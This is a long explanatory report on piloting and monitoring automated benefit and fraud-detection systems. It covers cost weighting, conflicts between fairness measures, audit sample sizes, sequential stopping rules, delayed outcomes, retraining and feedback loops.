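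Predictive accuracy is another poor substitute. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. But a correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear. Even if a model perfectly predicted which claimants would miss a renewal deadline, the agency would do better to send them a reminder than to close their cases early.

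### Weighting errors and counting savings

To combine different errors, an agency has to decide how bad each one is. The fraud model from the first section correctly flags 420 claims a month and wrongly flags 580. Suppose each unsound claim it stops saves $1,000, and each of the 1,000 flags costs $40 to review. The monthly gain is $420,000 minus $40,000, or $380,000, which is about $655 per wrong flag. If a wrong flag does more than $655 of harm to a claimant on average, the model does more harm than good.

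This break-even figure is easier to debate than an exact price for hardship. A day's delay probably costs most people less than $655, while losing a month's income usually costs more. Exact weights vary widely even in fields that have studied them for years. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as wrongly labelling someone high-risk.

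Wang and colleagues weigh the benefits and harms of a proposal to predict which Medicare patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, and to give their operations to others. It would prevent 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The proposal makes sense only if preventing one futile operation is worth postponing nearly four useful ones.

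Savings need a similar correction. Suppose a tool denies 2,000 treatment requests worth $5,000 each, and the agency announces a saving of $10 million. An audit sample then shows that 13% of the denials were wrong. The programme owed those 260 patients $1.3 million of care, which doesn't count as a saving, so the corrected figure is $8.7 million.

The agency must also subtract the denials staff would have made without the tool. If staff would have denied 1,500 requests, 150 of them wrongly, they would have made 1,350 correct denials, compared with 1,740 with the tool. The tool therefore adds 390 correct denials, worth $1.95 million, and 110 wrong ones. The agency must then subtract the cost of the software and of handling appeals, and decide whether the remaining savings justify refusing necessary care to 110 more people.

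KFF describes a similar Medicare pilot, which tested whether requiring prior authorization for routine ambulance journeys would save money while maintaining access and quality of care. The pilot saved about $650 million over four years and met its requirements, and Medicare extended the checks nationwide in 2020.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a fraud model scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 10% of claims need investigation, and in group B, 5% do. In both groups, the model finds 60% of those claims and wrongly flags 6% of the rest.

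| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims needing investigation | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong flags | 54 | 57 |
| All flags | 114 | 87 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 47% | 66% |

Whether the model treats the groups equally depends on the measure. A person with a sound claim has a 6% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group, but a flag is much more likely to be wrong in group B than in group A.

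If the agency lowers the share of group B's flags that are wrong to 47% as well, while still finding 30 of the 50 claims that need investigation, it can wrongly flag only 27 of that group's sound claims, or 2.8%. The rate in group A is still 6%, so people there with sound claims are now more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

Chouldechova proved that better engineering can't remove this conflict unless the model stops making wrong flags altogether. Call the share of a group that needs investigation *p*, and the share of flags that are correct *v*. In a group of *N* people, the model makes *p* × *N* × recall correct flags. For each of those it makes (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* sound claims gives

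false positive rate = recall × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If two groups have the same recall and the same *v*, but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

American courts use a score called COMPAS to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The vendor replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

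Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. First, scores should be calibrated in each group, so that among people scored at 20%, one in five is a true case. Second, true cases should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who are not true cases should also have the same average score in both groups.

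A few lines of algebra show the conflict. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals *p*, the share of true cases. Let *y* be the average score of true cases and *x* the average score of the others. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal shares of true cases in the two groups or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to scores that caseworkers assign by hand.

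An agency must therefore name its fairness measure before the pilot, so that it can't pick a flattering one afterwards. The Digital Transformation Agency's Statement 12 requires Australian agencies to document trade-offs between measures. If a flag stops someone's money, the false positive rate should take priority, because it measures the chance that a person who has done nothing wrong will be flagged. If staff use flags to decide whom to question, they also need to know how often a flag is wrong in each group. Amsterdam had to make this choice for its welfare fraud pilot.

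*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the false positive rate falls when more low-risk people enter the calculation, even if nobody's treatment changes. If the agency in the example starts scoring another 1,000 people from group A who all have sound claims, and flags none of them, the group's false positive rate drops from 6% to 2.8%, although the same 54 people are still wrongly flagged. Agencies should publish the counts as well as the rates, and decide in advance who is included in them.

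DWP's model flagged some age groups more often but less accurately, so people in those groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The proofs that the measures conflict don't justify that disparity.

### Better than caseworkers, or good enough?

An agency also has to choose a baseline for judging results. One view is that a system succeeds if it does better than the existing process. Coglianese and Lai (2022) take this view in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, arguing that human decision-making already suffers from fatigue, prejudice, poor memory and groupthink, and is far from transparent. The Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), based on a lecture, adds that human judgments are noisy as well as biased, and predicts that algorithms will improve accuracy across a wide range of settings.

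SNAP's figures partly support this view. Suppose that 10% of a new tool's denials are wrong, compared with 17% under the existing process. If the agency rejects the tool for missing an absolute limit of 5%, it will make 700 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 denials than it would with the tool. The agency also can't assume that the existing process is sound just because people run it. The Medicare inspectors also found that 18% of denied payment requests met the rules, and that human error in manual reviews was a common cause.

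The argument for an absolute standard is that the existing process can be too poor a baseline. In fiscal year 2024, case and procedural error rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. A tool with a 70% error rate would be an improvement in Georgia, even though an eligible family is entitled to its benefit regardless of how badly the state treated other families the year before.

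Equal error rates can also hide different harms. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans, not in the same way with the bias removed. If a caseworker misreads a rule, the mistake affects that caseworker's claims, but the same mistake in software affects every claimant in the same position until somebody corrects it.

Both views also leave out other ways of improving the process. Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to compare AI with non-AI options, and they report that Virginia requires its agencies to show that AI is the best of several options. If clearer letters and ten more caseworkers would cut wrong denials from 17% to 8%, a tool that cuts them only to 10% would be the wrong purchase, even though it improves on the existing process.

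An agency needs both a comparison with the existing process and a fixed ceiling on serious harm, because they serve different decisions. To justify expansion, the system should beat the existing process on similar cases judged by the same reviewers, and stay below the ceiling. Before pausing the system, the agency must consider where the cases will go. Moving claimants from a tool that gets 10% of cases wrong to a fallback process that gets 17% wrong would hurt them. If both the tool and the existing process exceed the ceiling, the agency has to reject the tool and fix the process.

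### Conditions that no score can offset

Some requirements don't belong in a weighted total, because a good result elsewhere can't make up for failing them. One is a lawful basis for the decision. The Medicare inspectors found insurers denying requests on clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan. Software trained on those denials could reproduce them with near-perfect accuracy, and patients would still be denied care that the coverage rules allow.

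Another measure is whether claimants get an explanation they can contest. SNAP reviews partly cover this. According to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, reviewers record an error when a notice is unclear, even if the denial was correct. But the error rate counts an unclear notice and a wrongful denial equally, so a pilot should make adequate notice a separate pass-or-fail condition.

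Wang and colleagues argue that agencies should presume predictive optimization to be illegitimate. They define it as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person. They raise seven objections, including shifting data, unequal errors, gaming by the people scored, and the limited predictability of social outcomes. They test these objections on eight systems in areas such as bail, child welfare, hiring and credit, and find at least partial evidence for every objection in every system.

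The objection most relevant to benefits is about whether people can contest decisions. To do so, they need to see the data about them, understand how the model used it, and have someone able to correct mistakes. Providing this takes staff and money, which reduces the savings that justified the system. None of the eight systems appeared to provide it satisfactorily. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and agencies should have to justify a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

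The argument doesn't cover every benefit decision system. Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies hand-coded eligibility rules, and none of their eight cases is a benefits programme. A fraud model is a borderline case because it often estimates whether a claim is false now instead of predicting what someone will do later.

Supporters of algorithms reply that human judgment is also inaccurate, biased and hard to explain. This answers the objections about accuracy well, and some of those objections rest on disputed evidence. Wang and colleagues cite Dressel and Farid's study, in which people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* reanalyses the same data and finds that statistical methods outperformed those people in important ways. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that a flawed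 system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

The reply is weaker on contestability. A caseworker's private reasoning may be as obscure as a model's, but the caseworker can cite a rule and the facts that meet it, and a tribunal can check both. Software that applies written rules can do the same. A score drawn from hundreds of variables usually can't be checked this way unless someone makes the decision again on grounds the claimant can see.

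A pilot is worth running only if some result could justify wider use. If the agency has no legal authority for a decision, or can't give refused claimants a reason they can challenge, no error rate, however low, could justify wider use, and a pilot would put people at risk without serving any purpose. But the agency can often settle doubts about accuracy in shadow mode, without affecting any claims. Wang and colleagues suggest published priority categories and partial lotteries as alternatives to prediction. A fraud unit could use either to choose which claims to check, and would then have no model to pilot.

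## Setting the limits: sample size, repeated checks and false alarms

Once an agency has chosen its measures, it has to decide how bad a result must be before it stops the system. Supporters of fixed numeric limits argue that officials under pressure to keep a system running will find reasons to wait unless they have set a number in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, criticises a developer for promising only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a dangerous system "if we determine" that the risk is too great, and calls for precise thresholds instead. The same developer set numeric limits for releasing a model, including a limit of 1 in 20 on how often the model answers restricted questions, but outlined no process for withdrawing a model already in use.

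Critics reply that people learn to manage the number instead of the problem. For example, states can lower their SNAP payment error rate by making small overpayments. A limit also covers only the harms somebody foresaw. A cap on wrongful denials doesn't count people who gave up because a new upload page didn't work on their phones. And an unlucky sample can push a sound system over its limit and halt a service that people depend on.

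The usual compromise is to set two limits. Crossing the lower one is a warning and leads to a larger audit. Crossing the higher one pauses the system unless a named official signs a written reason for keeping it on.

Setting limits in advance deals well with chance variation, because an agency can calculate how often a sound system will cross each limit. Gaming is harder if auditors from outside the programme draw the sample. Unforeseen harms are the most difficult problem because no preset limit will catch them, so officials need the freedom to stop a system that hasn't reached any limit, and they need to hear about trouble early. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to give people ways to report problems, to consider making some of those channels anonymous, and to check whether certain demographic groups are missing from a system's users.

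The override is the weak point of the compromise. If officials can renew it indefinitely, the stop limit is just another warning. Each override should expire after a few weeks, and a second one should need approval from outside the programme.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose 5% of a system's denials are wrong, and the agency wants to know if that share rises to 8%. It audits a sample of denied claims. Some samples will contain more than 5% errors by luck, so the agency has to choose an acceptable false-alarm risk, which is the chance of crossing the limit when the true rate is still 5%. It also has to choose the test's power, the chance of crossing the limit when the true rate has reached 8%. Common choices are a false-alarm risk of 5% and power of 80%, which means missing a rise to 8% one time in five.

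The number of denials to audit is then

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 383

The square roots measure how much individual cases vary at each error rate. The multipliers come from the normal curve, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842. In a sample of 383, the agency would expect about 19 wrongful denials at the old rate and 31 at the new one. The limit of 27 falls between these two numbers.

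The size of the rise matters most, because it enters the formula as a square:

| Rise from 5% to | Denials to audit | Random draw that yields this many from a group with 5% of denials |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,118 | about 62,400 |
| 8% | 383 | about 7,700 |
| 10% | 150 | about 3,000 |

The last column shows the difficulty for any agency that promises to watch for unequal errors. To find 383 denials from a group that accounts for one denial in 20, it would have to draw about 7,700 at random. Few agencies will audit that many. The alternative is to oversample by drawing 383 denials from that group and a separate sample from everyone else. The agency must then weight the results by each group's share of denials before it calculates an overall rate. If the group's error rate is 8% and everyone else's is 5%, the overall rate is 5.15%, whereas pooling two equal samples without weighting would give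 6.5%.

The 383 figure also assumes the agency knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 834 audited denials from before the change and 834 from after. This is a good reason to audit the existing process before a pilot starts.

The 5% and 80% are conventions from scientific research, where a false discovery is usually considered worse than a missed one. A benefits agency may consider a missed rise worse than a false alarm. If its fallback process works well, an unnecessary pause takes some staff time, while a missed rise leaves people without money they are owed. With the same 383 cases, an agency that accepts a 20% false-alarm risk would catch the rise to 8% about 93% of the time.

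### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The calculation above covers a single check. Suppose the agency audits a fresh sample every week and applies the same limit each time. A sound system has a 5% chance of failing any one check, so the agency should expect two or three false alarms a year and has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one. After a few of these, staff may start to ignore the alarm.

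Simulations in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) show the same thing. The paper is about how to monitor models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. In runs of 36 monthly checks, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time in any given month, but in 82% to 86% of the runs, at least one of the 36 intervals missed it.

Adding new cases to the old ones at each check, instead of starting a new sample, reduces false alarms from repeated checks but doesn't eliminate them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recalculated an ordinary statistical bound as a sample grew to 1,000 cases. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and it was wrong that often when they checked it only once. With repeated checks, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon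 rose above 10%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk among all the checks. With 52 checks, each has a risk of about 0.1%, and the sample needed for 80% power rises from 383 to about 909 a week. Another remedy is to treat the first crossing as a warning and pause only if a second, fresh sample also crosses the limit. This lowers the chance of a false pause during the year from 93% to about 12%, but a pair of samples has a 64% chance of catching a real rise to 8%, compared with 80% for a single sample.

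### Stopping boundaries for a pilot

Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago, because they wanted to end a trial early if a drug was killing people, without ending good trials because of chance results. They required stronger evidence to stop early than at the planned end. The Haybittle–Peto rule requires a result about three standard errors from the expected value at every interim check, then applies nearly the ordinary standard at the end. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts even stricter and relaxes steadily as data accumulate.

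Suppose an agency audits 100 denials a quarter during a year-long pilot and wants to stop the pilot if more than 5% of denials are wrongful. The table shows how many wrongful denials, counted from the start of the pilot, would stop it at each check.

| Denials audited so far | Ordinary test, repeated | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| 200 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
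| 300 | 22 | 27 | 23 |
| 400 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

These counts use the normal approximation, so a statistician might adjust some of them by one case. Both boundaries keep the false-alarm risk for the whole year near 5%, and both still have about an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 8% by the end of the year. However, their limits are high in the first quarter, when 11 wrongful denials in 100 would stop the pilot under the ordinary test but not under either boundary. An agency that finds these limits intolerable can lower them by accepting a higher false-alarm risk.

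### Control charts and running sums

These boundaries need a planned end, which a system in permanent use doesn't have. Factories have long used control charts to monitor processes that run indefinitely. The agency plots the error rate of each sample and acts when a point is more than three standard errors above normal. If it audits 100 denials a week and normally finds 5% wrong, the limit is 12 wrongful denials. A system still at 5% reaches that limit about once in 234 weeks. But a system whose error rate has risen to 8% reaches it only about once in ten weeks, because each point reflects a single week's sample.

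A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries results forward from week to week. Each week the agency adds the number of wrongful denials and subtracts 6.4, a figure between the 5 it expects from a sound system and the 8 it wants to detect. It resets any negative total to zero. Suppose five successive weeks produce 8, 7, 9, 8 and 9 wrongful denials. All are well below the chart's limit of 12, but the running total climbs to 1.6, 2.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 9.0, passing an alarm level of 8 in the fifth week. With that alarm level, a standard approximation puts the average time to detect a rise to 8% at five or six weeks, with false alarms no more frequent than on the chart.

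Both tools depend on where the agency sets the limit, and limits copied from industry practice can be useless. Xu tested a chart and a stability index, each at thresholds common in the lending industry, on simulated portfolios whose models were still within tolerance. The index raised a false alarm in every run, and the chart did so in nearly every run.

### Tests that stay valid at every check

Statisticians have since developed tests that an agency can check as often as it likes. Such a test can be understood as a bet against the claim that the system is sound. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. In the running example, each wrongful denial that auditors find multiplies the stake by 1.6 (0.08 / 0.05), and each correct denial multiplies it by about 0.968 (0.92 / 0.95). If the true error rate is 5% or less, the odds don't favour the monitor, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20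 is at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore check the stake after every case, raise the alarm at 20, and keep the risk of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. If the true rate is 8% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 400 cases on average, only slightly more than the 383 needed for a single check.

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this type of test to deployed models. Their method first uses cases with known answers to calculate an upper bound on a model's error rate. After launch, it calculates a lower bound on the new error rate, designed to hold at every check. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen by the user. A change in the incoming cases therefore shouldn't raise an alarm unless it makes the model noticeably worse.

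This protection makes the test cautious. In one simulation, 1,000 cases with known answers left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerance added another 5. A system with a measured error rate of 5% would then set off the alarm only when the lower bound for its new error rate passed 12.5%. An agency that wants to detect a rise from 5% to 8% needs a smaller tolerance and far more cases.

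A long period of good performance can also slow the alarm. After 1,000 audited cases at a 5% error rate, the stake in the example would typically have shrunk to about a thousandth of its starting value. If the error rate then rose to 8%, it would take roughly 860 extra cases just to bring the stake back to that value. An average error rate since launch is also slow to reflect a change. If a system runs at 5% for a year and then at 8%, the average takes another year to reach 6.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas track such an average when conditions change gradually. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead.

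Restarting the test regularly also solves the problem of the shrunken stake, but it changes the guarantee. One of Xu's rules starts a new test every month and compares them all. With a 5% setting, it guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average, whereas a test that is never restarted can use the same setting to guarantee at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm. An agency should know which guarantee it has.

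*Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a monitor that suits an agency whose oversight committee meets on fixed dates. The monitor limits the risk of a false alarm across all scheduled reviews, provided each review has enough data.

### How fast these tests detect harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on simulated data and on images they had deliberately distorted. With handwritten digits, shifting the image was the only distortion that consistently made the model worse by more than the tolerance, although others looked more serious to the human eye. With photographs, only the thickest artificial fog consistently did so. The method was good at ignoring harmless changes, but these results may not carry over to benefit claims, which are very different from images.

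Later researchers have mostly tried to detect harm faster or with fewer known answers. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) looks for unexpected changes in the pattern of a model's errors and adapts to mild changes in the incoming cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to guess the answers to unaudited cases, then uses a few audited ones to correct that model's bias. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) needs no known answers after launch and relies on a second model trained to predict where the first will go wrong.

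| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | US medical spending survey | Alarm after about 115 cases, against 475 to 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method |
| Prinster and colleagues | Bicycle hire records | About 190 cases, against about 605 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images that gradually deteriorate | Alarm about 160 steps after harm began, against 200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language model answering harder questions | About 220 steps, against 250 |
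| Amoukou and colleagues | US census data, predicting income across states and years | Caught 48% of harmful changes, on average about 430 steps after the change |
| Xu | Simulated mortgage portfolios, 4,000 loans a month | Median delay of 45 months, against 16 for a CUSUM |

The rows aren't comparable because they differ in the size of the change and the permitted false-alarm risk. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a risk of 25%, while Prinster and colleagues allowed 1% in the comparison above. Timans and colleagues found the same trade-off on satellite images and ship-engine data. A plain running average reacted quickly but raised false alarms, and every method with a guarantee took longer.

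In Xu's study, the method that took 45 months ignored changes in how many borrowers repaid early and reacted only when the model got worse at predicting which ones would. The faster CUSUM also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the number of early repayments had changed substantially. In benefits, a recession could raise the number of claims without making a model worse at sorting them. An agency that wants an alarm only when its model gets worse at sorting claims may have to wait years for it or audit many more cases.

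None of these experiments used benefit decisions. The evidence that the tests control false alarms is strong because it includes proofs as well as simulations. It is unknown how quickly the tests would catch a failing benefits system, and an agency can best find out by running them on its own past decisions with errors added.

An O'Brien–Fleming boundary is probably enough for a pilot with a fixed end and quarterly reviews, and it is easier to explain to a minister. The newer tests are more useful for a system in permanent use, where staff look at a dashboard every day.

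### When the true answer arrives late

All these methods depend on knowing which decisions were wrong. Appeals are a poor source of this information, partly because they can take months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and its known outcome. An agency that waits for appeals before judging a system could wrongly deny thousands of claims during that period.

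Late results can also be misleading. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a sequential test's guarantee still holds when results are delayed, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Appeals can easily break this condition. Suppose 100 people appeal against January's denials. An obvious mistake takes a month to reverse, while a disputed medical case takes six. After a month, tribunals have decided 50 appeals and reversed 40 of the denials, a rate of 80%. By July they have decided the other 50 and reversed 10, so the final rate is 50%. The agency should compare each month's decisions with earlier months' after the same length of time, and never mix new appeals with old ones.

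An audit sample shortens the wait to weeks, since staff can decide a case again straight away. Other signals arrive sooner still, and they need limits of their own. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Early signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | More than 5% of claims undecided at the legal deadline, two weeks running | Move staff to the queue and stop sending new cases to the slowest step |
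| Denial rate | Two percentage points above the same month last year | Audit 383 of that month's denials |
| Data errors | More than 1% of records with a missing or impossible income | Hold all denials based on those records the same day |

The denial rate covers every case, so it is easy to measure with precision. If a system decides 10,000 claims a month and normally denies 20%, chance alone moves the rate by about 0.4 points, so a rise of two points is almost certainly real. The rise may still be harmless, for instance if a publicity campaign attracted people who don't qualify, so it should lead to an audit and not directly to a pause. By contrast, if a payroll feed breaks and thousands of incomes are missing, no statistical test is needed before holding the denials that depend on them.

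Incoming claims can provide a weak warning. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied a model trained on Californian census data to Washington, DC and South Dakota, whose populations differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

Cao's method audits more cases when the incoming cases change, but only audited errors can set off the alarm. The extra audits help most when routine audits are rare. If an agency checks every hundredth decision and the system goes wrong just after a check, 99 more decisions pass before the next check. Watching the incoming claims can shorten that delay. But a harmless change may also trigger the extra audits, and in Cao's experiments the method then sent nearly every case for audit. An agency should set a maximum on the extra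 audits before launch, because one unusual month could otherwise use up the year's budget.

Early signals miss some problems wherever an agency sets the limits. Solozobov added artificial changes to about 590,000 card and online transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. Signals based on the data and the model's scores caught every change that altered the incoming transactions. They missed changes that affected which transactions were fraudulent but not how the transactions looked. In benefits, this could happen if a new law stopped counting child maintenance as income. The applications would look the same, but the old software would refuse people who now qualify. Only redeciding some of the cases would reveal the problem, so an agency should keep auditing a small random sample even when every early signal is normal.

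### Stopping for harm and stopping for futility

Most of the limits described so far are meant to stop a system that hurts people. Researchers also stop clinical trials for futility, when a treatment does no particular harm but is unlikely to prove useful by the trial's planned end. Public agencies rarely write this kind of rule, although a useless system still uses money and staff time.

Suppose the existing process gets 10% of denials wrong, and a pilot is meant to show that a new tool gets only 6% wrong. The agency plans to audit 400 of the tool's denials and will count the pilot a success if 30 or fewer are wrong. Halfway through, auditors have checked 200 and found 20 wrong. The tool is doing no worse than caseworkers, so it hasn't crossed any limit on harm. But for the pilot to succeed, the tool can make at most ten errors in the remaining 200 denials. If its true error rate is 10%,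 as the results so far suggest, the chance of that is about 1%. If the true rate is 6%, the chance is still only about one in three.

Before launch, the agency could have set a written rule to end the pilot at the halfway point if current results gave it less than a 10% chance of success. Such a futility rule doesn't make a false success more likely, because it never lets the agency declare success early. It can, however, end a pilot of a tool that would have improved as staff learned to use it, so Jowell's advice to let pilots run their full course applies most strongly here. A sensible rule would leave out the first weeks of results and allow only one futility check, fairly late in the pilot.

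A system in permanent use has no planned end date at which officials must judge whether it has failed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause, under which they would evaluate a system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing. Officials who only have to consider abolition could easily keep a disappointing system. The clause would be stricter if the system's authorisation expired unless it had met a stated target. Britain's model for Universal Credit advances would be a natural candidate for such a test because its direct savings are small.

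An agency should stop a pilot on moderate suspicion of harm, because claimants may be harmed while it waits for more evidence. It can wait for stronger evidence before stopping for futility, since the delay mainly costs the agency money. After a stop for harm, the agency also has to review decisions the system has already made, which is usually unnecessary after a stop for futility. If the agency records only that a pilot "ended early", nobody will know whether past claimants need their cases reopened.

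## When retraining is the right response

When a system crosses one of its limits, the team that built it will usually offer to retrain it. Retraining works when the model is out of date because claimants or their data have changed. It does little to fix most other causes of bad results, and can make some worse.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | What the agency would see | Remedy |
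|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Missing or impossible values, starting on one date | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
| Changed claimants or data | The model sorts recent claims worse than older ones | Retrain on recent cases |
| Changed benefit rule | Errors begin when the new rule takes effect | Rewrite coded rules; retrain a statistical model on cases decided under the new rule |
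| Badly set cut-off | The model still ranks claims well but flags too many or too few | Move the cut-off |
| Prejudice in past decisions | The model agrees with past officials but not with independent reviewers | Get new labels, or terminate |
| Wrong target or no lawful basis | The model predicts something the law doesn't ask about | Terminate |

Auditors can tell these causes apart by sampling recent wrong decisions and recording why each was wrong. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants Australian agencies to weigh the cost, delay and likely effectiveness of each remedy.

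A cut-off problem can easily look like a failing model. The fraud model from the first section finds 60% of the claims needing investigation and wrongly flags 6.2% of the rest. If the share of claims needing investigation fell from 7% to 3.5%, the model would make 210 correct flags a month and about 602 wrong ones, so 74% of its flags would be wrong, up from 58%. That would set off the specimen trigger, although the model would be sorting claims as well as before. Retraining would change little, while a higher cut-off would reduce the wrong flags. But the model would then miss more claims that need investigation, and the agency might decide it was no longer worth running.

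When a benefit rule changes, a model trained on past decisions needs retraining on decisions that follow the new rule. If a law stops counting child maintenance as income, for example, a programmer can correct a calculator with hand-coded rules in an afternoon, but retraining a model on the last three years of decisions would teach it the old rule again. Staff would have to redecide a sample of those claims under the new law before retraining the model.

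Retraining also can't remove prejudice from the records it uses. Suppose 100 claimants born abroad and 100 born in the country each failed to declare a part-time job. Officials recorded 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second as fraud, and the rest as honest mistakes. A model trained on these records will rate the same omission as twice as likely to be fraud if the claimant was born abroad. Retraining it on more such records would make it reproduce the officials' prejudice more accurately, and a test on held-back records would show an improvement because those records contain the same prejudice. The agency needs new labels from reviewers who can't see where the claimant was born or what the first official decided.

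If a model is trained to predict the wrong outcome, retraining it on better data only makes it better at predicting that outcome. ImpactPro, the tool that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs, would have become better at predicting costs. Choosing a different outcome to predict amounts to building a new system, which needs its own pilot.

### Outcomes known only for people the agency checked

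A fraud unit learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. Statisticians call such records selective labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of bail. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to trial. Similarly, banks don't find out whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. A test on the available records therefore measures a model's errors only among people whose outcomes are known because of earlier decisions.

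How an agency labels the benefit claims it never checked affects the retrained model. Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 10% of each group's claims are unsound. Staff check 500 random claims from group A and find 50 unsound, then check 100 random claims from group B and find 10 unsound. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as sound, the rate of unsound claims in its training data will be 5% for group A and 1% for group B. The retrained model will then rate group A as five times as risky, although the true rates are the same.

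Leaving out the unchecked claims solves the problem in this example, but only because staff picked the claims to check at random. Usually the model selects them. The fraud model in the first section missed 280 unsound claims a month, and none of those would appear in a training set made up of flagged claims, so the next version would have no examples of the kind of case the current one misses. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model accepts only applicants with one trait and all of them turn out well. Retraining on those cases pushes the model's weight on that trait to the highest value allowed, without any evidence about the people it rejects.

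Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on knowing how staff chose the cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines decisions by people who may have seen things that are not in the records, as a judge does in court. Without further assumptions, its method can give only a range for some results. A precise figure requires assuming that the recorded facts explain the choice of cases and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The first assumption fails if a caseworker investigates a claim because the claimant sounded evasive on the phone.

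Fairness checks have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a model can pass a check that covers only accepted people by learning to accept people with similar outcomes in each group, even though the groups as a whole remain unequal.

A benefits agency can usually take an unflagged or refused claim from its files and decide it again, whereas a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The agency can also use the random audit sample that it uses to measure a model's errors as a source of labels for retraining, as long as it keeps the training cases separate from the test cases.

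### When flags become training data

A feedback loop begins when a model's flags determine which cases enter its next training set. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how extreme such a loop can become. They represent police records as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and an officer visits the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

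Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If *x* is area B's share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

0.11*x* / [0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)]

This is larger than *x* unless one area already has all the balls, so Area B's share keeps growing, and in the long run the officer goes only there. If both areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck, and the system never detects that the areas are alike.

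The loop can run quickly if old records are discarded. Suppose a fraud unit divides each month's checks between two groups in proportion to the fraud it found in each the month before. The true fraud rates are again 10% and 11%, and the unit starts with an even split. The ratio of the second group's checks to the first's then grows by a tenth each month, so the second group would receive 76% of checks after one year and 97% after three.

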